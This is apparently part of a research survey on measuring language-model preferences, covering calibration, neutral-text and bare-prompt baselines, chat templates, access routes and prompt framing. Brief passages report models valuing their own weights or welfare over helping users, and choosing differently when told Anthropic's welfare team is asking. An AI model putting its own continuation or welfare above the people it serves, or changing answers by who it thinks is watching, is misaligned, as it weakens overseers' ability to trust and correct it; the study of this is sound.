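Suppose an experimenter puts "N/A" in the context slot, keeps both chores, and finds that the model chooses the metaphors 80% of the time. Following the calibration recipe, the experimenter uses this result as the content-free score and divides by it. The corrected result under "N/A" is 50%, whatever the model prefers. If a colleague's recommendation raises the choice of metaphors to 90%, the odds rise from 4 to 9, and the corrected odds are 9/4 = 2.25, or 69%.

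A second model might choose the metaphors only 20% of the time under "N/A" and 36% of the time after the recommendation. Its corrected odds are also 2.25, so its corrected score is 69% too, even though the two models have opposite leanings. Like subtracting a neutral baseline, the correction leaves only the effect of the recommendation. The 69% would be a reasonable measure of that effect, but it would be misleading if read as showing which chore either model prefers.

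Classification researchers can safely aim for an even split between labels because "N/A" is neither a good review nor a bad one, and because they can check the corrected labels against known answers. When contextual calibration cut PaLM 2-S's accuracy from 81% to 57%, the drop showed that the placeholder was faulty. But a choice between chores has no correct answer, so if a faulty placeholder changed the preference score, nothing in the data would show that the new score was worse.

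An even split of answers is a poor substitute for that check. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied models that gave the same label to nearly every text. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of 45 such combinations of model and label words. Batch calibration made the answers even in all 45 but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the labels still carried no information about the texts, and nobody could tell these cases from the 36 successes without the correct labels.

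In *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, He, Long and Roy (2024) adjusted a model's parameters instead of its output. They trained the model to give equal probabilities to all labels after sentences such as "A message without purpose." Performance rose after the first batch of 32 such inputs, but with further training it fell and became unstable. They therefore stop training early, because a model trained too far might give equal probabilities whatever the input. In a preference experiment, such a model could appear to have no preferences.

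Bias is hardest to distinguish from preference when the answers are the names of the options. Guo and Yuan used "circle" and "square" as arbitrary names for two classes of text. All five models they tested leaned toward "circle" before seeing any worked examples, and with four or more examples they almost always answered "circle". In classification, this is a bias, since neither shape has anything to do with the text. If an experimenter asked the same models which shape they preferred, the lean could come from the word itself, a preference for circles, or both. Dividing the probability of "circle" by its probability after "N/A" would remove the lean without showing its cause.

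Word frequency doesn't reliably predict which label word is favored. In the 14 cases where one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the more common word was favored in only 7.

The correction is more complicated when one option's name takes more tokens than another's. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes normalizing the probability of the full label to account for length, then dividing by its probability after content-free inputs. The division has the same drawback as before if the labels are the things the experimenter wants the model to compare.

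Domain-context calibration could do even more damage. Applied to the chores, it would scramble the words of each option and divide the model's original choice rates by its choice rates for the scrambled versions. If the model prefers writing metaphors, it may choose that option even when the words are scrambled, simply because "metaphors" is among them, and the correction would remove that effect. Fei and colleagues corrected for the effect of individual words because it interfered with classifying tweets, but in a preference experiment that effect may be part of the preference.

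Using "(A)" and "(B)" as the answers avoids much of this difficulty. A model's tendency to choose the letter A is clearly a response bias, and the experimenter can measure it separately from the chores.

### When to empty the options

To check for position and label bias, the experimenter can keep the chore question and empty both options:

> Which of these two tasks would you rather do?
>
> (A) N/A
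>
> (B) N/A
>
> Answer only with (A) or (B).

The options mean the same thing, so a semantic preference can't explain a lean toward either one. If the model chooses A in 70% of trials, the instrument has a response bias, at least when the options are empty. The experimenter can detect this bias without using any of the real comparisons.

A second version, with "(B) N/A" listed above "(A) N/A", separates the effect of the letter from the effect of the position. Suppose the model chooses A 70% of the time when A comes first and 55% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds of choosing A are 0.85 and 0.20. Half their sum, 0.52, is the bias toward the letter A, and half their difference, 0.32, is the bias toward the first position.

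Empty options can also show whether a cue biases the model toward a label. If the context includes a worked example that ends with "(A)", the model may copy the letter regardless of the chores. The experimenter can test this by running the empty options with and without the example. If the model chooses A 70% of the time without the example and 85% with it, the example has pushed the model toward that label, which may also explain some of the example's effect in the real trials.

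Both task slots have to be empty. A choice between "N/A" and writing four metaphors could still reflect a preference, since the model could take "N/A" to mean no work. Even with both slots empty, the model might refuse or point out that the tasks are missing, so the experimenter has to report how much probability goes to the permitted labels, as Buchanan and Foster do with their completeness index.

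The 70% is a sign that the instrument may be biased, but it shouldn't be used to correct the real trials, because response bias can change with the options, as it did for Mistral Large. The poor transfer between datasets in Bhatt and Ivanova's experiments also suggests this. A control closer to the real trials would put the same chore in both slots, for example "Convert twenty temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius" as both A and B. This keeps the length and vocabulary of a real option, which Fei and colleagues found to matter, while giving the model no reason to prefer either answer.

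Other studies can also use calibration as a diagnostic. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in computer systems, applies contextual and batch calibration in a separate experiment to test whether known label biases could explain the models' lopsided predictions. The corrected scores don't replace the benchmark's main measure.

An experimenter who wants to subtract a response bias can estimate it better from the real options than from "N/A", provided that every pair appears in both orders. The estimate is the log-odds of answering "A", averaged over the two orders. Each chore is option A equally often, so the preference between them cancels out and only the bias toward A remains. For a single pair, subtracting this bias gives the same result as the position term in the Bradley-Terry formula. The method is batch calibration, except that it balances the order of the options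 instead of relying on balanced correct answers. If the metaphors had always been option A, the average would have included the preference too, and subtracting that average would have removed both the preference and the bias.

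## Does neutral text leave a model's choices unchanged?

Counterbalancing removes position and label effects, but it can't show whether the text in the context slot itself influences a model's choices. An experimenter can test for this by comparing the model's choices under neutral text with its choices under the bare prompt. Because the bare prompt is also a kind of context, a difference shows that at least one of the two influences choices, but not which one. Experiments of this sort have mostly found small average shifts, though individual choices often shift much more than the averages.

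### Neutral passages about homes, energy and work

Zheng and colleagues ran a direct test on 15 invented situations, five on each of three topics: buying or renting a home, wind or nuclear power, and remote or office work. Each situation came with a Reddit opinion for each side and two neutral Reddit passages, one on-topic and one off-topic. Five open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 E4B, made every choice in both orders and all six formats. The table gives the average change from NoContext in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

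| Choice | On-topic neutral text | Off-topic neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Buying over renting | −0.31 (−8.78 to 8.07) | +1.19 (−2.15 to 4.06) |
| Wind over nuclear | +2.58 (−2.75 to 8.30) | −0.54 (−2.50 to 1.64) |
| Remote over office work | +7.87 (−2.19 to 16.61) | +1.71 (−1.30 to 4.16) |

Every interval includes zero, so none of the six shifts is statistically significant. But the off-topic intervals for the average shift extend only about 4 points from zero, while the on-topic interval for remote work runs from a small fall to a rise of more than 16 points. Each situation had only one on-topic passage, so the 7.87-point shift could reflect the subject of work arrangements or just the five passages chosen to represent it.

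On-topic text moved the housing average by only 0.31 points, but the interval is almost 17 points wide. The interval comes from resampling the five situations, so it can be that wide only if the situations moved in opposite directions, typically by around ten points. Definitions of "apartment" and "condominium" therefore probably changed the model's choices in individual situations, even though they were neutral on average across the topic.

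The choice of baseline also changed how strong the opinions appeared. These are the effects of the work opinions, each measured toward the side that the opinion supports.

| Baseline | Opinion for remote work | Opinion for office work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoContext | 20.01 | 7.81 | 27.82 |
| Off-topic neutral text | 18.31 | 9.52 | 27.83 |
| On-topic neutral text | 12.15 | 15.68 | 27.83 |

With NoContext as the baseline, opinions favoring remote work appear two and a half times as strong as those favoring the office. With on-topic text as the baseline, the office opinions appear stronger, and both intervals include zero. The sum of the two effects stays the same apart from rounding, because the baseline cancels out and leaves only the gap between the two opposed opinions. A baseline that leans toward remote work lowers the measured effect of the remote-work opinions and raises that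 of the office opinions by the same amount, so a faulty neutral text can distort any claim about which opinion had the larger effect. In housing and energy, where the neutral texts had smaller average effects, switching baselines changed each opinion's effect by about 3 points at most.

Although the off-topic shifts were small, text about another subject can still affect a model's choices if it describes a similar pattern. Zheng and colleagues also asked the five models to accept or reject false claims about wind energy, one of which was that turbine gearbox oil has to be changed every 500 hours. The passage before that claim described a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed frequent, complete fluid changes. Across nine false claims, passages from outside wind energy raised acceptance from 13.7% to 28.2%. Acceptance of true statements stayed at about 89%, although it had less room to rise.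 To check that a text is content-free, an experimenter has to look for parallels with the options as well as shared subject matter.

### Evidence that preferences stay put

The main evidence for stability comes from *Utility Engineering*, which placed its preference questions after material from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The model saw a bug report, some code and a proposed fix, then had to say, for example, whether it would prefer that OpenAI's model weights are saved from deletion or that it saves a child from terminal illness. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers fitted utilities with and without the software material, correlated the two sets, and reported high stability.

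They also revealed the software material in ten stages and tracked the utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes. For GPT-4o-mini, the lines fitted to these utilities had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. If the slopes are per stage, the utility that changed fastest drifted by about 0.6 in total, on a scale from roughly −3 to 3. A drift of that size would hardly affect a choice between a global catastrophe and a free kayak, two of the study's outcomes, but it could reverse a choice between outcomes with similar utilities.

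The correlation can also be high even when many choices change. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and the added text shifts each one by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The utilities before and after would correlate at 0.96, yet two outcomes that started 0.2 apart would swap places almost a third of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that unrelated text preserves the broad ranking, but much weaker evidence that it preserves the order of any close pair.

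### Evidence that choices move

D'Avenia and Basile (2025) used the Political Compass Test in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*. The test's 62 statements, such as "All authority should be questioned", produce two scores between −10 and 10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Models answered in prose, and a second model converted the answers into degrees of agreement. The researchers placed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article about a household object, a musical genre or a US president before the question. They repeated the test with 40 combinations of wording and pressure to take a side.

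The main results come from a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified to stop it refusing questions. The paragraph about tables (the furniture) moved the model's economic score 1.19 points to the right, nearly as far as the paragraph about Joe Biden moved it to the left (1.30 points). The paragraph about Donald Trump moved it 5.25 points to the right.

All six objects (table, bottle, cup, plate, sink and chair) moved the model toward economically right-wing and authoritarian positions, although only five of the twelve shifts were significant after correction for multiple tests. The average economic shift was 0.90. The neutral texts seem to share this lean, but it could also come from the bare prompt, which is the baseline for all six comparisons. The objects may have affected the answers partly because the model sometimes drew an analogy between the object and the political question. In at least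 one answer, it responded as if it were a sink.

The same paragraphs about objects had little effect on Mistral 7B. D'Avenia and Basile tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the shift in Llama may not carry over to larger models.

*Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) shows that text can change a model's choices even when it differs from harmless text by little more than a pronoun. Five models chose a masculine or feminine pronoun to fill the blank in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair". In some trials, an earlier sentence said that the mechanic had called to tell the customer that *her* car would be ready in the morning. This reveals the customer's gender but not the mechanic's, yet a feminine pronoun in the earlier sentence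 made all five models more likely to choose a feminine pronoun for the blank. Four models' choices correlated with cultural stereotypes about the roles when there was no earlier sentence, but most of those correlations disappeared when it was added.

The earlier sentence gives no information about the mechanic, but it isn't content-free, because it contains a form of one of the options. Kumar and colleagues also tested two unrelated sentences with no pronouns, which are closer to a content-free context. These still shifted the answers, but considerably less. Llama 3.1 8B was a partial exception, since its answers to individual sentences did not consistently change less with the unrelated text.

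The researchers then tested whether each sentence could have a fixed tendency toward "he" or "she" that the earlier pronoun only shifts up or down. That account failed for 19% of 180 sentence pairs in Qwen 2.5 7B and for 52% in Phi-4, with the other three models in between. In those cases, it is doubtful that the model has a single underlying tendency that an experimenter could recover by subtracting the effect of the context. For OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, the failure rate also depended on the order of the options in the prompt. It was more than a quarter when the masculine option came first and only 3% when the feminine one did.

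### Stable averages and unstable answers

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured average and individual changes in the same data. They put contexts of about 10,000 tokens, composed of made-up words of three to eight random letters, before questions from four standard benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times without a context and 20 times with one (twice for each of ten contexts).

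Let Δ<sub>i</sub> be the change in the accuracy of a model's answers to question *i*. The study compares two summaries:

$$\text{average change} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i, \qquad \text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

If a context raises accuracy by 20 points on half the questions and lowers it by 20 on the rest, the average change is zero and the instability is 20. Instability is calculated from absolute values, so increases and decreases don't cancel, and chance variation between samples would produce some instability even if the context did nothing. The researchers estimated that amount by resampling the answers given without a context, and subtracted it. They also calculated the average loss of accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, with a similar correction. Some of the results are below, in percentage points. MMLU-Pro covers many academic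 subjects, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and benchmark | Average change | Instability | Loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Grok 4.20, MMLU-Pro | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of an average hiding changes on individual questions. Adding made-up words had little or no effect on its average accuracy, but accuracy fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Accuracy barely changed on most questions, and the most improved and most degraded tenths accounted for 88% of the total change.

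Each Δ<sub>i</sub> averages over ten different nonsense strings, so most of what remains is an effect that the strings share on that question. In a preference experiment, rotating through many neutral texts may therefore still shift the model's choices between particular pairs of options, even when the texts contain no real words.

It is also hard to predict which answers will change. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model had an average correlation of 0.00 with those in another. Within GPT-5.4, different kinds of irrelevant text (made-up words, random tokens, web pages and unrelated questions) affected some of the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.37. Ten tokens were enough to change some answers, but the changes they caused in GPT-5.4 had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000 tokens. An experimenter therefore learns little about a long neutral text by testing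 a short one.

Preferences have no correct answers, but these changes in accuracy still show that meaningless text can alter a model's choices, because its accuracy on a question can change only if its answers do.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from aggregation. *Utility Engineering* reports correlations over whole sets of outcomes, and Zheng and colleagues average their neutral-text figures over five situations. Both results could look stable even if individual choices changed, as they did in the benchmark questions.

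Aggregation can't explain the political results, because those shifts remained after averaging over 62 statements and 40 prompt versions. Their size seems to depend on the model, since the same paragraphs shifted Llama's results but hardly changed Mistral's. A newer or more capable model isn't necessarily steadier in every respect. GPT-5.5 was the most consistent of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested without reasoning, but training models to follow instructions reduced consistency in both families where they compared versions before and after. In Google's Gemma 4 12B, the loss in the worst tenth rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

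Tasks also differ in how strongly a model prefers one option over the other. The same influence changes the choice rate less when the preference is strong than when the options are nearly tied, so a study with mostly strong preferences will show more stable choices. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. When a model's answers to a question varied more without a context, adding one tended to change them more, although the rank correlation was a modest 0.21 once they used separate answers to measure the variation and the change. The variation didn't predict whether the change would be for better or worse.

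The response format may matter too. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points, which suggests that meaningless text has more effect in experiments that require an immediate label. However, reasoning doesn't protect against text with a message. When Zheng and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason, accounts of success elsewhere moved its choices by 24 points more than they did without reasoning.

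No study has varied the text, the task and the model together, so how much each contributes is unknown. A preference experiment can test whether its own neutral text changes choices by running every pair with both the neutral text and the bare prompt. It should then report the average shift and the average absolute shift, after subtracting the variation that appears when the bare prompt is repeated. Calling the text neutral requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the shift lies within a margin chosen beforehand, because a nonsignificant average shift is not enough evidence.

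### Telling a model to be neutral

An experimenter might try to avoid these problems by asking the model to disregard the context. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* reports results for both this approach and removing the cue. In its main task, a model matched positive and negative words with its own name or a competitor's. When GPT-4o was not told its identity, 51% of its pairings favored GPT over Claude, close to chance. The figure rose to 91% when a system prompt identified it as ChatGPT. Adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased weakened GPT-4o's self-preference only slightly and did not change Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

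The instruction also made little difference in more realistic decisions, in which the models rated a job candidate, a security product and a medical chatbot. Without it, their ratings favored whatever was associated with their assigned identity 65.6% of the time. When the researchers repeated six of the twelve versions with the instruction, the figure was 64.9%.

Zheng and colleagues had somewhat more success with the instruction "Please remain objective when answering this question." It narrowed the gap between opposed Reddit opinions from 55.5 to 46.5 points in housing, from 39.9 to 32.1 in energy, and from 27.8 to 23.7 in work. At least four-fifths of the original gap remained in each topic.

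A second reminder, to evaluate external information critically, made the five open-weight models more cautious even when there was no external information to evaluate. In the tasks about caution, it reduced their rate of less cautious choices from 42.7% to 34.2% without any passage, and from 28.6% to 25.4% after accounts of failure. Because the rate fell more without a passage, the measured effect of the accounts shrank from 14.1 points to 8.9. Zheng and colleagues call this apparent gain in resistance "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness". An experimenter who uses such an instruction therefore has to add it to the baseline as well and check how far the baseline moves.

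### Declaring that there is no preference

Researchers can also state indifference as a fact in the prompt, as Ren and colleagues did when simulating users who liked or disliked risk. In one question, they asked which of two equally good phone cases the user would take, vivid tangerine or muted pewter. They counted a test case as shifted if changing the user's attitude to risk moved the color choice by more than 15 points.

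In each of the five models, at most 3.6% of the 477 test cases shifted when the prompt said the user strongly preferred one kind of color, compared with 38% to 76% when it said the user was indifferent. The researchers call this difference the neutrality gap. Where a choice shifted both with the statement of indifference and without any statement about color, the direction was the same in 1,237 of 1,240 comparisons. The association between risk and bright colors was already present without the statement of indifference, and adding the statement didn't remove it.

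A stated direction gives the model a strong reason to pick one option. The weakest effect Ren and colleagues measured on the color questions was 6.2 in log-odds, enough to raise the probability of picking that option from 50% to 99.8%. The attitude to risk can then do little to change the answer. A statement of indifference favors neither option, so even a moderate influence from the rest of the prompt can decide the choice.

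In 515 of 800 comparisons on a separate set of questions, the models correctly reported at least 90% of the time that the user had no preference, yet their choices still shifted by more than the threshold. Asking a model whether it understands that a context is neutral is therefore a poor way to check whether the context leaves its choices unchanged.

A feature can distort the result an experimenter is measuring even when the prompt says the user doesn't care about it. In a simulated investment choice, the prompt said that the user was indifferent to color and that the funds' brochure colors were random. Changing the user from risk averse to risk seeking raised the choice of the more volatile fund by 95.0 points when its brochure was vivid and by 69.5 points when it was muted. Three of the five models produced this gap, while the other two showed almost none or a slight reversal. Averaging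 over both color assignments doesn't fully correct the estimate. In four models, the average effect of the user's risk preference was still less than 90% of its size without colors.

Rewording the declaration didn't help consistently. Ren and colleagues tried paraphrases, explicit limits on what the attitude to risk should affect, outright prohibitions and detailed life stories. With the life stories, between 40.5% and 71.1% of test cases still shifted. Adding an "indifferent" answer either left the problem in place or, in one model, made the user's attitude to risk matter much less in questions that were about risk.

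The researchers also intervened on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the prompt. When the text of the options and the question could not draw on the risk description at all, the unwanted shifts fell by 72% to 88%. But the models use the same route to answer questions about risk, so the description also had almost no effect on those answers. Blocking only a fifth of the relevant components cut the average unwanted shift from 33 to 10 points, but removed about half the intended effect.

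## Is a bare question free of context?

Neutral text is usually compared with the bare prompt, but the bare prompt may itself bias a model toward some options. Trhlik and colleagues examined this by asking the same questions alone and within four writing tasks. They concluded that asking a question alone is also a context.

### The same question in five settings

The writing tasks were a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post and a vlog script. A line before the question named the task, and a line after the options instructed the model to reason within that task before choosing.

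Five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were matters of taste, such as better vibes or cooler people. The other two, life expectancy and democracy, have published measures. Each model judged all 105 pairs of countries in both orders, 20 times for each trait and setting, which took 126,000 prompts. Including a second experiment on 50 outcomes, the study collected more than 1.2 million choices.

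For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether any two settings led to different choices. Of the 300 tests, 37% were significant (40% for matters of taste and 31% for measurable traits). They also tested Llama 3.3 70B with reworded prompts and at different sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is.

| What changed (Llama 3.3 70B) | Significant tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
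| Setting | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Wording | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

At the 5% threshold, about 5% of tests would be significant by chance, so the results show no sign that temperature mattered and only weak evidence that wording did. The setting had a clearer effect. However, the shares count detectable differences but don't measure their size, and the 60 tests overlap because each setting appears in four of the ten pairings.

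Across all six traits, Llama 3.3 70B chose the United States over Brazil in 94% of its consistent judgments under the bare prompt and in school essays. The figure fell to 77% in news articles, and neither country had a significant lead in Reddit posts or vlog scripts.

Trhlik and colleagues re-examined an audit that had found a lean toward the Global North. They measured this lean as the average rank of the southern countries minus the average rank of the northern ones. It varied across settings by an average of 1.9 places on the matters of taste and 0.4 on the measurable traits. Compared with its own average over the five settings, every model shifted toward the North under the bare prompt and toward the South in vlog scripts.

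The shift toward the North under the bare prompt may not have made every model favor the North. Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned toward the South on matters of taste, and the shift may only have weakened that lean. Even so, an auditor who used only the bare prompt would overestimate how much these models favor the North when they write Reddit posts or vlog scripts.

### Stable rankings and unstable exchange rates

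The second experiment covered deaths averted in seven regions, sums of money, animals saved, resources for AI systems, world events, and changes to the model itself, such as a shutdown. The researchers fitted a separate Thurstonian scale for each model in each setting.

The outcomes stayed in roughly the same order across settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. World events, such as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, moved least. But among 50 outcomes, a correlation of 0.96 corresponds to a root-mean-square shift of about four places. On average, 60.8% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings.

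Some of these changes affect conclusions about safety. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing vlog scripts and for none in the other three settings, including the bare prompt.

Fitted utilities also imply exchange rates, such as how much money is worth one life. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues calculated the ratio of the two utilities in each of the five settings, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. The median result averaged 2.47 across models, ranging from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

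The factor of 2.47 compares the two most extreme settings for each pair of outcomes, whereas a typical pair of settings differed by a factor of 1.55. Sampling error also widens the gap between the largest and smallest of five estimates.

Exchange rates also depend on the scale's zero point, which the researchers set at the outcome "no change". Suppose outcome A has a utility of 2 and B has a utility of 1, so A is worth twice as much as B. If another setting raised the value of "no change" by 0.5 relative to both, their utilities would become 1.5 and 0.5, and A would be worth three times as much as B. The model would still choose between A and B exactly as before. A change in an exchange rate is therefore weaker evidence of a changed preference than a change in the model's choices.

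### How far the claim holds

The results support a modest version of the claim, that choices under the bare prompt can't stand in for choices in other settings. An outcome's rank under the bare prompt differed from its rank in the other four settings by 2.7 places on average. This average was 3.0 for Reddit posts and about 2.3 for each of the other writing tasks. The bare prompt was the second most unusual of the five settings, though not by a wide margin.

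The models' reasoning under the bare prompt had a recognizable style too. It was formal, like the reasoning for school essays, and more hedged than in any other setting. The models usually reached a verdict in the final third of their reasoning, compared with around the midpoint for news articles.

The experiment can't establish the stronger claim that the bare prompt pushes models away from their real preferences, because none of the five settings is known to be neutral. The vlog task might push models toward the South without the bare prompt pushing them toward the North. The comparison also depends on which writing tasks the researchers chose. If they had added a legal brief and an encyclopedia entry, the average might have moved closer to the bare prompt's result.

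The bare prompt did have the advantage of limiting position effects. The researchers discarded judgments that changed when the options swapped places, and every model lost the fewest judgments under the bare prompt. For Claude, 11,581 of a possible 12,600 remained, compared with 9,077 for Reddit posts. But a model can answer consistently in both orders and still be influenced by the setting.

### What models write when given almost nothing

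A chat model receives more text than the experimenter types. A chat template adds markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, and it often adds a system prompt, a standing instruction the user may never see. So even a bare question reaches the model as a message to an assistant.

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) removed the template. They gave 16 open-weight models one of 36 short openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark, and let them continue for up to 4,096 tokens. A language model then labeled each of the resulting 256,000 texts by subject.

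The four model families wrote about different subjects. Programming and mathematics made up more than half of the texts from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family. Llama had the largest share of literature, at 9.1% of its texts. Religion accounted for 4.6% of DeepSeek's texts and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

When Kwon and Zou put the template back, the models often instead asked what the user wanted. Given "Let's think step by step", for example, a model might ask what the user would like to think through. Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a company blog post about the study, describes the template as forcing the model into an assistant persona.

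Removing the template replaces the assistant's tendencies with those of a program that continues documents, so the model still isn't neutral. These tendencies differ by model family. Qwen's tendency to write exam questions could especially matter for preference experiments, because a question with options (A) and (B) looks like an exam question. Whether Qwen therefore responds to preference questions as if they were exam questions is untested.

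The topics a model writes about are also weak evidence of what it would choose, because they may only reflect how common each topic was in its training data. GPT-OSS almost never wrote about law, but Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse than the other families on legal benchmarks. A model that writes a lot of code unprompted might still choose the metaphors over a programming chore.

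### The route to the model

The same question can also reach the same model through different software. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave models 18 dilemmas in Korean, each with two options and a one-letter answer. They ran each dilemma 40 times, swapping the labels in half the trials. They first used a command-line program available to subscribers for Anthropic's models and a client that signs in with a user account for OpenAI's. They then repeated the experiment through the raw API, which lets software send requests directly to a model.

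| Model | Average change in choice rate | Dilemmas where the favored option changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31 points | 4 of 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 26 points | 3 of 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 points | 2 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17 points | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 points | 1 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 point | 0 of 18 |

With 40 trials per route, chance alone would change the rate for an evenly split dilemma by about 9 points on average, and by less for a lopsided one. The changes for Anthropic's models are larger than that, but those for OpenAI's models are not. The access route can still affect OpenAI's models, since GPT-5.5's choice rates shifted by 25 points through a third client.

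Part of the change for Opus came from response bias. In one dilemma, it answered B in all 20 trials with the original labels and all 20 with the labels swapped. Counterbalancing turns this into a perfect 50/50 split, as if the model had no preference between the options. Won and colleagues call this position lock, and they counted a dilemma as locked if the most common letter was the same under both labelings. They also measured how decisive the model appeared:

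$$\text{extremity} = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18} 2\,\left|P_i - 0.5\right|$$

Here *P<sub>i</sub>* is the share of trials in which the model chose a given option in dilemma *i*. An extremity of 0 means the model split its choices evenly in every dilemma, and 1 means it always chose the same option within each dilemma.

Opus was locked on 11 dilemmas when accessed through the command-line program, and its extremity was 0.34. Through the raw API, it was locked on seven, about what an indifferent model would show by chance, and its extremity was 0.66. An experimenter who used only the command-line program would have concluded that Opus had much weaker preferences than the API results suggest. Won and colleagues argue that a low extremity can't be interpreted without checking for position lock. They don't claim that the access route changes a model's values or that the higher figure is the true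 one.

To test whether a system prompt could cause shifts like these, the researchers added a generic one, written for an AI agent, to the raw API requests. It changed Opus's choice rates by 17 points and Sonnet's by 13. Opus, which had refused to choose in 85 of 720 trials without the prompt, no longer refused. But the new choices were no closer to those from the command-line program, so the cause of that program's particular effect is still unknown.

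Translating a bare question may also change how often a model reasons before answering. With the same model and settings, Opus reasoned first in 78% of trials in English but only 21% in Korean.

Other studies have found differences between APIs and chat interfaces, though in accuracy or behavior rather than preferences. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average through APIs. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reported nearly twice as much negative behavior from ChatGPT-4o through the API as through the chat interface. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, so no single correction would make API and chat results comparable.

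An experimenter can at least record how requests reach the model. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) specifies that each request was a separate call through the same gateway, with one system message and one user message.

### The assistant's role and the person asking

A model trained as an assistant might read "Which of these two tasks would you rather do?" as a question about which task would be more helpful. Its answer would then describe the assistant's job rather than the model's own preference. Anthropic tested something close to this in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

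The model chose between two tasks at a time, drawn from a set of 3,600, and carried out the one it preferred. The standard prompt stated that the choice was entirely up to the model. In other versions, the model chose without having to do the task, or was told that other AI agents would complete the task it didn't choose. Three more versions asked which task seemed most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful.

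Apart from the question about helpfulness, the different versions produced rankings that correlated at between 0.73 and 0.89. The ranking by helpfulness correlated at only 0.48 with the ranking by preference. If the model had treated the standard question as one about helpfulness, those two rankings should have been much closer. This counts against the simplest way the assistant role could explain the choices. But the role could still affect the choices in other ways, for instance if training had taught the model which tasks an assistant ought to find interesting.

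A separate experiment showed that who asks can also matter. Anthropic had models choose between a change intended to improve their own welfare and a chance to provide minor help, such as saving a user several hours. The plain question asked which the model would prefer. A second version began "We are on the Anthropic model welfare team", and a third noted that training might lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The table shows how often each model chose the welfare change.

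| Model | Plain question | Welfare team named | Note about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

Anthropic gives the last two figures for Mythos Preview in one order in one place and in the reverse order in another. The table uses 83% for the welfare team because the card's main result uses that figure and it fits the pattern in the other models.

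Naming the team multiplied the odds of choosing the welfare change by about 3.4 for Mythos Preview and 4.5 for Opus 4.6, but by only 1.2 for Sonnet 4.6. The three models ranked in the same order in every version, but the gap between Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.6 doubled from 19 points to 38. The change of wording would therefore alter conclusions about how much more one model cares about its welfare than another, but not about which model cares more.

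Within a version, only 8% of Mythos Preview's answers differed from its usual choice when Anthropic reworded the scenarios and changed the order of the options. Trhlik and colleagues' experiments showed a similar contrast, with rewording having little effect and a new setting having a larger one. The plain question, which Anthropic calls neutral, leaves the model to infer who is asking and why. Naming the welfare team gives the model that information, and perhaps a hint about which choice would be welcome.

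*Preference Dissociation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) claims that framing affects task choices much more widely. According to its abstract, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 reported such shifts in four models, and the new study found larger shifts in fifteen models from eight providers, using about 88,000 trials. The abstract also says that the study was preregistered and gives test statistics between 8 and 24 for individual models. These are highly significant, but test statistics grow with the number of trials, so they don't measure the size of the shifts.

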